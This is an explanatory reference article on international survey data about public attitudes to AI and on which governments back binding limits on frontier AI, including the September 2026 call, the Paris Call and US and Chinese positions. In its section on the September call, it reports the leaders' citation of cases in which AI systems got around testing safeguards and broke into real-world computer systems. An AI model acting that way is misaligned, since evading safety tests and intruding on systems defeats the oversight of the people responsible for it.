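In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% of Indian adults were mainly concerned about AI, the second-lowest share among the countries surveyed. In GlobeScan's survey that July and August, 40% of Indians in Generation Z (born roughly between the late 1990s and early 2010s) called the dangers of AI "very serious". That tied India with the United States for the highest figure among 33 markets.

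Non-answers explain some of the difference. Excluding them raises India's figure in Pew's survey to 26%, which would still rank third-lowest. The rest must come mainly from who was surveyed and what they were asked. GlobeScan's figure covers young Indians who are online, while Pew's covers adults of all ages, most of whom had heard little or nothing about AI. GlobeScan also asked how serious a problem AI's dangers are for the world, and people can call those dangers very serious and still be pleased to have a chatbot.

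Sampling error matters less. GlobeScan questioned about 970 people per market, and if a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error for that group would be around 6 points. An error of that size could move India down several places, but not to the bottom of the ranking, where the shares are 12% to 13%.

Italy, by contrast, shared the highest level of concern in Pew's survey, at 50%, and was near the bottom of GlobeScan's ranking. Age may be part of the reason, because older people were more worried in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In Greece, for example, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

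Indonesia is similarly hard to place. It is among the most optimistic countries in Ipsos's data, but YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* found that Indonesians were the most likely to describe themselves as "cautious" about AI, at 34%. Americans, by contrast, are among the most worried whether the question concerns daily life, society or global dangers.

### How much difference is left to explain?

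The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutes, asked adults in 29 countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 people and found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, with the rest due to differences between individuals in the same country.

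Countries can still differ a lot when only 6% of the variation lies between them. For yes/no outcomes, this share is usually calculated as σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between countries in log-odds, so a share of 6% gives a σ of about 0.46. On average, 60% of adults were worried that AI would take over many jobs. About two-thirds of countries should then fall between 49% and 70%. Finland was at roughly 43% and the Philippines at roughly 82%. Nationality is a weak predictor of what any one person thinks, but the difference between 49% and 70% is considerable for a government that answers to a majority.

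The figure may understate variation worldwide, because nearly all of the 29 countries are rich. Fieldwork also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the apparent difference between countries could be a difference between years. Bautista and colleagues measured the size of the variation but did not include possible causes in their models, so they did not test any explanations for it.

Several causes are difficult to test together when they are correlated with each other. Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between national income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. In a statistical model that includes both, this correlation multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − 0.81²), or about 2.9. That makes the margin of error 1.7 times as wide, and it was already wide because there were only 25 countries. Most of what is known about income, jobs, awareness,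 trust and culture is therefore correlational.

### Income and growth

Income is the explanation with the most evidence. In the Ipsos data for 2024, every country with income per person below about $36,000, after adjusting for local prices, expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, according to Economics Observatory. It also summarises a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that those in countries with higher socio-economic development tended to be less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The study suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about the risks, and more of them do service jobs that generative AI can automate.

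The relationship looks strong in Ipsos's mostly online data but weak in Pew's 2025 data, where interviewers also reached people without internet access. It is also a weak guide to individual countries. The Philippines, a middle-income country in Southeast Asia, was the most worried of the 29 countries about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery alike.

Recent income growth might matter more than the level of income, but it looks like a contributing cause at most. People whose living standards rose quickly along with new technology have reason to expect more of the same, which would fit South Korea and Singapore. Incomes in Italy and Greece have grown little or not at all since 2008, and people in both countries are worried. But Poland has grown fast and was still slightly more worried than the median country in 2025, and Americans are just as worried as Italians despite having become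 much richer than them.

### Fear for jobs

South Korea and Australia offer the best test of whether fear for jobs drives the general mood about AI, because 76% of people in each country expected job losses in 2026. Yet 53% of Australians were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, while in South Korea 21% were mainly excited, at least about as many as were mainly concerned, according to АПН's figures.

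If about 21% of South Koreans at most were mainly concerned about AI, then at least 55% of all adults there (76 − 21), a majority, expected job losses without being mainly concerned. Gallup's British interviewee similarly separated expectation from concern, worrying about jobs in general but not personally. Many South Koreans may also accept job losses in exchange for something they want. Bautista and colleagues found that they, like the Japanese, were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

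Fear for jobs could still make people within a country more worried about AI, and the rise in both job fears and worry among young Americans suggests that it does. But it cannot explain why Australians are so much more worried than South Koreans, since people in both countries expect AI to affect jobs in the same way.

### Awareness and use

If knowing more about AI made people worried, worry should be most common in the countries where the most people had heard a lot about it. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot and the share who were mainly concerned is about 0.36. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Among people who answered the question about feelings, the correlation falls to about 0.23, which corresponds to 5% of the variation between countries.

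The table above shows why it is so low. Brazilians and South Koreans were equally aware of AI, yet Brazilians were three times as likely to be mainly concerned. The Japanese had heard more about AI than Americans and were much less worried. Poushter and colleagues found that, within countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are often more excited about it than others.

Use of AI does not separate the worried countries from the hopeful ones either. The United States and Singapore have opposite public moods about AI, yet estimates collected by Economics Observatory put use at about 55% of adults in the United States and over 60% in Singapore, though the estimates come from different sources. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia use AI at work at least semi-regularly. Yet Egypt is one of the three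 countries where Gallup found more negative feeling than positive.

Gallup found that frequent users generally feel more positive about AI, but in the survey that Stuff reported, young people who used AI more often were also more worried, particularly about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Both findings can be true, because regular use may make people like the product while giving them more specific complaints about its makers. Such complaints would suggest support for regulating companies rather than rejection of AI.

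### Trust in government

Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in Ipsos's 2025 survey, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81% (a chart caption in the same chapter gives 91%). Pew asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI *effectively* and found a similar pattern. Trust was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, where people were less worried about AI than in the median country. It was 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece, where worry was high.

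Trust could plausibly lead to hope, since a person who expects the authorities to prevent the worst uses of AI has less to fear from it. But satisfaction with the government, or with life in general, could produce both. Pew found that in many countries trust in the national regulator depends on party and on support for the governing coalition, so many answers may reflect opinions of the president or prime minister more than opinions of AI.

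Comparing American parties gives a rough idea of how much trust in regulation might affect worry about AI. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats (including people who lean towards each party) trusted the country to regulate AI, a gap of 18 points. In 2026, the share who were mainly concerned about AI differed by 7 points between the parties. If trust caused that entire difference, each 10 points of extra trust would lower worry by about 4 points. The 50-point gap in trust between Singapore and the United States would then account for about 19 points of worry. That would be a large effect, but smaller than the 34-point gap in worry between the United States and South Korea in 2025. The estimate is also probably too high, because Republicans and Democrats differ in much besides trust.

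### Media and culture

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more likely to be negative about AI. Since all nine countries are rich, income cannot easily explain the difference. The media are a plausible cause, because news, films and arguments about AI travel quickly between countries that share a language.

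The evidence that English-language media make people warier of AI is circumstantial, though. Ipsos found that people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely to disagree that AI's benefits outweigh its harm to the environment. This criticism may have spread through their media, or people there may already have cared more about the environment. And if English-language coverage made people hostile to AI in general, Americans should be unusually wary of most uses. In the survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed, Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery.

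"Culture" is even harder to test, because it can mean almost any difference that the other explanations don't account for. Familiarity with robots in Asia might explain why people in Japan and South Korea are comfortable with robotic surgery, but not why people in the Philippines were the least comfortable of all. Comparing English- and French-speaking Canadians would better separate the effect of the media from that of national conditions, because the two groups share a federal government and a national economy but follow largely different news. If English speakers were clearly more worried about AI than French speakers of the same age, education and occupation, that would support the idea that English-language media contribute to the worry.

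## Which governments press for binding limits on advanced AI, and which resist them?

In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and for work towards an international institution that could help verify it. Neither the United States nor China, whose companies build the most capable models, was among them. President Trump rejects international control of AI outright. The Chinese government supports UN oversight in principle, but its main policy statements contain no offer to limit Chinese models. Britain, France and Japan have signed a voluntary declaration but did not help launch the September call.

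### The September 2026 call

A few days earlier, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained why he was phoning other leaders about AI. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of development. Støre also texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026).

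Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the text on 21 September, the day before the UN General Assembly's annual debate began. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges AI's potential benefits before citing recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world computer systems. The leaders then make three requests:

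1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI models cross agreed levels of capability.

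The heads of state or government of 17 countries signed: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

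Published counts of the countries backing the call differ. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 countries plus the Commission, and Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, gives 22 countries. Another country may have joined overnight, but the higher figures more likely come from counting signatories instead of countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and von der Leyen does not represent a country. The call is still open to other leaders.

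Zeff and colleagues describe the movement behind the call as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. That description fits the leaders who started the movement better than those who signed the call. Seven of the 20 countries are not usually considered Western, and five of those (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the Group of 77.

### How binding are the measures in the call?

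The call has no legal force, and it does not make clear whether the measures it proposes would have any. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a news agency report, describes them as "binding safety measures", but the word "binding" does not appear in the call itself. The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies and did not specify whether national laws or a treaty would require it.

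The third request comes closest to binding limits, but UN members would only have to explore the idea of creating an institution. Such an institution might have a treaty right to inspect AI companies, or it might only publish methods for national inspectors to use. States would meet when a model crossed a capability threshold, but the text does not commit them to stopping anything. The signatories have therefore not asked for binding limits, although they have come closer than most other governments.

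Aguirre's demands, none of which are in the September call, are an example of stricter limits. He wants governments to license AI companies before they develop a model and again before they release it, and to hold executives criminally liable for serious harm. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, and wants governments to keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets.

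The signatories could bar companies from their markets without American or Chinese consent. The EU already has a law of this general kind, the AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, so the call's first request largely matches rules that already apply there. Germany and Spain would therefore need to do less to meet the call than Kenya or Canada, which are outside the EU and would need their own laws to make testing mandatory.

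### What Canada and the European Commission want

Carney wants a worldwide "technology stability" body to help decide which norms and limits should apply to AI, Zeff and colleagues reported. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates national financial regulators and monitors whether countries adopt its standards, but its decisions are not legally binding. If Carney intends to follow the same model, the new body could start work without a treaty but would depend on national governments to enforce its standards.

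European leaders also want access to American models. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models but criticised the ban as "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported from that month's G7 summit of large, rich democracies. Von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives there that letting Europe's citizens and companies use the best models safely was in the "mutual interest" of Americans and Europeans, according to The National (2026).

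Access and safety are easier to reconcile if Europe and the United States trust the same tests. A European regulator that could see the results of independent evaluations would have less reason to keep an American model out, and American officials might have less reason to withhold it. European governments therefore have a reason to support common testing even if they aren't especially afraid of AI. The signatories of the September call similarly want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access".

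### The Paris Call

Macron did not sign the September call when it came out, but on 9 November he hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day's version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes "verification" among the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

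Unlike the September call, the Paris Call includes promises by companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed it. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control. The shutdown commitment covers training and internal use. The September call mentions testing only before deployment, which would miss a model that caused harm inside the company building it.

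Governments and companies also agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The wording is loose, however. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards, so a company in a country with weak standards has promised little. The signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help, but did not propose an international institution.

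Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it toothless. Under a shared limit, companies and governments would agree in advance on a level of danger at which development or release must stop. The Paris Call requires companies to be able to shut a model down but does not specify when they must do so.

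US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

### Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil

Britain wants an international AI agreement but has not clearly said that it should be binding. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies, Stanciuc reported. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) describes the aim as taking international AI standards to the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, none of which was among the first to sign the September call. But the G20 works by consensus, so the US government could block any text it disliked.

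Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on testing and on "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance". National rules are interoperable when they are similar enough that a company can use the same tests to satisfy several regulators. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no obligations under international or domestic law.

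France speaks strongly about oversight but also wants to compete in AI. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Xinhua reported that at the UN in September, he argued that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and should be able to audit models itself instead of relying on a few private companies. A cap on development could make it harder for regions to build that capacity, but independent audits would not.

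Japan signed the Paris Call but did not sign the September call at its launch. This suggests that Japan accepts international cooperation on testing but is less willing to endorse a new institution, though it may have had other reasons for not signing, such as too little time to study the text.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned in his speech at the UN that AI could deepen inequality unless countries prepare for it. He promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, industry and universities to apply AI to problems such as health and food security. South Korea had also joined the EU's statement welcoming the UN scientific panel in February, but it signed neither call at the outset.

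Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closer to demanding binding rules. He told the General Assembly that failing to regulate AI and the large technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission", and he accused a handful of these companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. But he did not specify whether regulation should come from a treaty or from national laws, and Brazil was not among the September signatories. Lula's complaint was mainly about concentrated private power, while Støre's was about companies losing control of their products, so a rule that satisfied one of them might do little for the other.

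India's position is harder to establish. India belongs to the Group of 77, which has repeatedly asked for comprehensive international frameworks for AI that include developing countries fairly. But the group's statements are compromises among more than 130 countries, so they are weak evidence of what any one member would accept.

### The United States

The US government objects even to a body that only assesses evidence. In February 2026, the American representative explained her country's request for a vote by calling the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate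 or stifle technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

Her two reasons would lead to different policies. If the problem is only the UN's mandate, the United States could still negotiate AI rules in the G7 or directly with China. If the problem is that rules would weaken the country against its competitors, it would have to reject any agreement, in any forum, that slowed American companies more than Chinese ones. Trump's speech in September pointed to the second reason. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, adding that the country would try to keep its lead in AI safely and responsibly. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that the message he heard from Trump was that only beating China mattered.

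The vote of 117 to 2 makes the United States look more isolated, and other countries more united, than they were. Paraguay's vote against the panel's members does not by itself show that it opposes international AI rules. Ukraine, which had joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel, abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, whom the Ukrainian representative linked to a leading state-owned bank. The 117 governments in favor voted only to appoint the panel's 40 experts.

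The American position had also hardened, at least in public. In August 2025, the United States let the Assembly create the panel and the dialogue by consensus. It was clearly willing to stand alone at that meeting, where it forced a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and, according to the United Nations, was the only country to vote against it. Six months later, the United States asked for a vote on the panel's members.

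The US government does not reject every control on AI. Its June ban on foreign users was a strict limit that it set alone. On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticised the commitment for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

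Some American AI executives want more international cooperation than their government does, so the US stance does not simply reflect the industry's. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the G7 summit that countries need an "international forum" to draw up safeguards. In September, according to Aguirre, he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council in favour of common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Companies may, however, find it easier to support common standards than limits on what they can build.

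### China

China and the United States take opposite positions on the UN's role in governing AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, calls for testing based on levels of risk, and states that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

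In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. At the same time, his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose subjects included computing infrastructure, shared data, common standards and help for developing countries, as well as safety. The proposed organization was thus mainly meant to spread AI and coordinate rules for it.

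When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's representative similarly asked it to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The United Kingdom also supports the panel, but its representative at the same meeting was more concerned with the panel's independence and asked it to publish its working procedures.

Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 action plan commits China to a cap on its models' capabilities, a pause in development or foreign inspections. Human control and risk-based testing are general principles that a government could apply through its own regulators. China does regulate AI at home, for example by requiring providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. But the government can change those rules without other countries' consent.

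China might accept binding limits if the United States did. It risks little by supporting UN oversight while the American government blocks it, so its present position does not show what it would do if an agreement were achievable. A proposal for inspectors to check Chinese and American models in the same way would be a clearer test. The September call mentions verification, and China did not join the call at its launch.

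### The UN dialogue and the European treaty

Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The UN General Assembly created it for governments to discuss policy and build consensus on non-military AI, not to negotiate a treaty. It gives smaller countries a place in the discussion, which matters to the Group of 77. When the Assembly set up the dialogue, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said it had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up on capacity-building and meaningful participation. The EU's representative stressed scientific independence and the inclusion of groups other than governments.

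One treaty on AI already exists, but it does not limit how powerful AI systems may become. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence and largely exempts research and development.

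Signing the convention does not bind a state, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Norway, Israel and the United States. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, so its signature is a poor guide to its position now. Even ratification would be weak evidence of whether a government wants limits on frontier AI.

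The earlier AI summits are an even weaker guide to which governments want binding limits, because none of their declarations created legal obligations. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed with the EU that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to inclusive and sustainable AI. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Japan and Nigeria were among those that signed its statement, according to a list from the Prime Minister of Canada, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, India as host gave more attention to access and economic development.

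### Sorting the governments

The table sorts 22 governments by applying four rules in order and stopping at the first that fits:

- A government whose leader has publicly rejected international control of AI belongs in "reject global control".
- A government whose leader or foreign minister signed the September call at its launch belongs in "ask for binding limits". This uses the term generously, because the call asks for mandatory testing without specifying a treaty.
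- A government that signed the Paris Call but not the September call belongs in "prefer voluntary measures".
- A government that has supported the UN panel or dialogue, alone or through a bloc, belongs in "support UN bodies without limits".

| Group | Government | Calls signed | Other evidence | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for binding limits | Australia | September | Joined the EU statement on the UN panel | No |
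| Ask for binding limits | Canada | Both | Proposes a "technology stability" body | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Finland | Both | Started the September call with Norway | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Germany | September | Already under the EU's AI Act | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Kenya | September | Member of the Group of 77 | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Netherlands | Both | Already under the EU's AI Act | No |
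| Ask for binding limits | Norway | Both | Started the September call with Finland | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Singapore | September | Member of the Group of 77 | No |
| Ask for binding limits | South Africa | September | Member of the Group of 77 | No |
| Ask for binding limits | Spain | September | Helped to lead the UN talks that created the panel | No |
| Ask for binding limits | United Arab Emirates | September | Foreign minister signed, not the head of state or government | Yes |
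| Support UN bodies without limits | Brazil | Neither | President demands regulation of AI companies | Yes |
| Support UN bodies without limits | China | Neither | Supports UN oversight; proposed a new organisation | No |
| Support UN bodies without limits | India | Neither | Group of 77 statements | Yes |
| Support UN bodies without limits | Indonesia | Neither | Group of 77 statements | Yes |
| Support UN bodies without limits | Israel | Neither | Joined the EU statement on the UN panel | No |
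| Support UN bodies without limits | Nigeria | Neither | Group of 77 statements | Yes |
| Support UN bodies without limits | South Korea | Neither | Joined the EU statement; plans a global AI hub | No |
| Prefer voluntary measures | France | Paris | President has urged democracies to regulate together | Yes |
| Prefer voluntary measures | Japan | Paris | Signed the 2025 Paris summit statement | No |
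| Prefer voluntary measures | United Kingdom | Paris | Wants a global agreement through the G20 | Yes |
| Reject global control | United States | Neither | President's UN speech; vote against the panel | No |

France, Britain and Brazil are the most important doubtful cases. Macron and Lula have both called for regulation, and Burnham wants an agreement that could turn out to be binding. Counting such statements would move all three countries into the first group, increasing it from 11 governments to 14. If a government had to ask for treaty obligations on frontier AI, the September call would not qualify anyone, and the first group could be empty. Any comparison with public opinion should at least hold whether the first group has 11 governments or 14.

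The positions of India, Indonesia and Nigeria are uncertain because the evidence comes from a large bloc's statements on their behalf. The United Arab Emirates' position is less uncertain. The evidence comes from its foreign minister, who can speak for the government, but a head of government's signature would be a stronger commitment.

Half the governments in the table are in the first group only because the table includes so many signatories. The 20 countries that launched the September call make up about a tenth of the UN's 193 members. The table covers advanced AI in general, and a government can take a different position on autonomous weapons.

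## Do government positions on advanced AI follow public mood?

Government positions on advanced AI follow public mood only loosely. Governments with more nervous publics were somewhat more likely to sign the September 2026 call, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it disappears among European countries. Several governments signed even though most of their people are excited about AI. Some countries with the most worried publics, above all the US, did not sign.

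### Which figures to compare

The September call is a useful test because it divided governments, unlike the UN vote on the scientific panel, where the United States was the only country in either Pew's or Ipsos's 2026 survey to vote against.

The main comparison uses Ipsos's question to measure worry, with Pew's question about daily life as a check. Pew's spring survey covered 36 countries besides the United States (Pew Research Center, 2026), including nine on the President of Finland's list of signatories: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. Pew's question would be the natural measure, but a median for each group needs a figure for every country, and АПН's summary gives the share of people who are mainly concerned for only four.

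Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) gives results for all 32 countries in the company's 2026 survey of 23,532 adults under 75, conducted between 20 March and 3 April. The table shows the percentage who agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. Nine of these countries signed the call at its launch. They include Ireland in place of Kenya, which Ipsos did not survey.

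| Position on 21 September 2026 | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Australia 67, Canada 67, Ireland 63, Singapore 58, Spain 52, Netherlands 47, Germany 41 | South Africa 53, Türkiye 48 |
| Did not sign | New Zealand 65, United States 64, United Kingdom 62, Sweden 57, Chile 50, Hungary 50, France 49, Belgium 46, Italy 45, South Korea 40, Poland 37, Japan 31, Israel 30 | India 63, Thailand 61, Malaysia 53, Mexico 51, Colombia 48, Peru 47, Argentina 44, Indonesia 43, Brazil 41, China 40 |

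The medians and probabilities below are this reference's own calculations. The nine signatories' figures are 67%, 67%, 63%, 58%, 53%, 52%, 48%, 47% and 41%, with a median of 53%. The median for the 23 other countries is 48%, Colombia's figure. The typical signatory therefore had a public 5 percentage points more nervous than the typical non-signatory.

### Holding income and region roughly constant

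Seven of the nine signatories are rich, compared with 13 of the other 23 countries. Since people in rich countries are more worried on many questions, income alone might explain the gap. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller groups of countries.

It also measures the share of people who are nervous minus the share who are excited, because this difference is less affected by some people's habit of agreeing with every statement.

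| Countries compared | Number (signed / did not) | Median nervous, signed | Median nervous, did not | Median balance, signed | Median balance, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 9 / 23 | 53 | 48 | +5 | −9 |
| High-income only | 7 / 13 | 58 | 49 | +13 | +8 |
| Outside Europe | 5 / 16 | 58 | 47.5 | −3 | −15.5 |
| Europe only | 4 / 7 | 49.5 | 49 | +9 | +10 |
| Without six English-speaking countries | 6 / 20 | 50 | 46.5 | +0.5 | −11.5 |
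| Britain, France and Brazil counted as signatories | 12 / 20 | 52.5 | 47.5 | +9 | −10.5 |

Among rich countries, the gap in nervousness grows from 5 points to 9, so income does not explain it. But the gap in the balance shrinks from 14 points to 5, which suggests that income explains much of it. The two measures give different results because people in middle-income countries are often both nervous and very excited. Indians, for example, are more nervous than Swedes, but 79% of them are also excited about AI, compared with 36% of Swedes.

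Region matters more. Outside Europe (counting Türkiye as non-European), the public was clearly more nervous on both measures in countries that signed than in those that did not. Within Europe there was almost no difference. The Netherlands signed and neighbouring Belgium did not, though their publics are one point apart. Germany signed even though its public is among the least nervous in Europe, while Sweden, whose public is among the most nervous, did not. European governments may have based their decisions on something other than public opinion, or they may have seen little reason to sign individually when the president of the European Commission had signed too.

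The English-speaking countries also contribute to the overall gap in nervousness, which falls to 3.5 points without Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders of Britain, France and Brazil have called for regulation or an international agreement without signing, but counting all three countries as signatories still leaves a gap of 5 points.

### Could the difference be chance?

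If someone picked one signatory and one non-signatory at random from Ipsos's 32 countries, the signatory would have the more nervous public about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. If signing were unrelated to nervousness, the figure would be 50% on average, and a departure at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The corresponding chance for the balance is about 13%. These results are not strong evidence of a relationship, but they don't rule out a modest one.

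Among the 32 countries, governments signed more often where more than half of adults were nervous. Of the 14 countries with a nervous majority, 6 signed (43%), compared with 3 of the other 18 (17%). But predicting a signature only where a majority was nervous would have been less accurate than predicting that nobody would sign. The first prediction would have been right for 21 countries, the 6 with nervous majorities that signed and the 15 without them that did not, while the second would have been right for 23.

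These probabilities also assume that the 32 countries resemble a random sample, which they don't. Ipsos chose countries where it can run surveys, most of them online, and where clients want results. The sample includes 9 of the 20 countries that signed (45%) but only 23 of the 173 other UN members (13%). It leaves out most of Africa and nearly all small states.

Ipsos left out 11 of the signatories, which could change the result completely. Pew surveyed only one of them, Kenya. The signatories' median would fall below 41% if all 11 publics were less nervous than Germany's, and would be 67% if all were as nervous as Canada's. The true median is presumably somewhere between, but the Ipsos survey doesn't show where.

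### Does Pew's question give the same answer?

Pew's results are also weak evidence for the same pattern. АПН named the four countries with the highest shares of mainly concerned adults and the five where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The other 28 fall in between.

| Position in Pew's 2026 survey | Countries | Signed the call |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried: Australia, the United States, Brazil, Canada | 4 | 2 (50%) |
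| In between | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Leaning towards excitement: Bangladesh, Ghana, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea | 5 | 0 |

The share of countries that signed falls steadily from the most worried group to the most hopeful, as we would expect if public mood mattered. But the groups at either end are very small. If the nine signatures had been distributed at random among the 37 places surveyed, there would be about a 23% chance that none of the five hopeful ones signed. If one of those five, such as Ghana, had signed, the hopeful group's rate would have been 20%, close to the rate in the middle group.

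The survey's 37 places also include the Palestinian territories, and Palestine is not a full UN member. Leaving it out would barely change the middle group's rate (7 of 27, or 26%).

### Countries that fit

Australia and Canada fit best, because their publics are among the most worried on both Pew's and Ipsos's questions and their prime ministers signed the call. Only 26% of Canadians told Ipsos that AI products excite them, the lowest share in any of the 32 countries. But Carney might have backed the call even if Canadians had been more hopeful.

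Ireland's government position matches its public's mood on Ipsos's question. The same is true of South Korea and Israel, where the public is at the hopeful end and the government stayed off the list. China's public also looks hopeful on Ipsos's questions, with 83% excited and 40% nervous, but the match there is less informative if people hide their worries from pollsters.

### Countries that do not fit

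The United States is the most important exception. Its public is about as nervous about AI as Canada's, yet its government rejects international control. On domestic policy, Ipsos reports that nearly all Americans want the government to play some role in AI, with high agreement across the parties that it should work to protect jobs. The Trump administration's stated policy, however, had been not to regulate AI at all.

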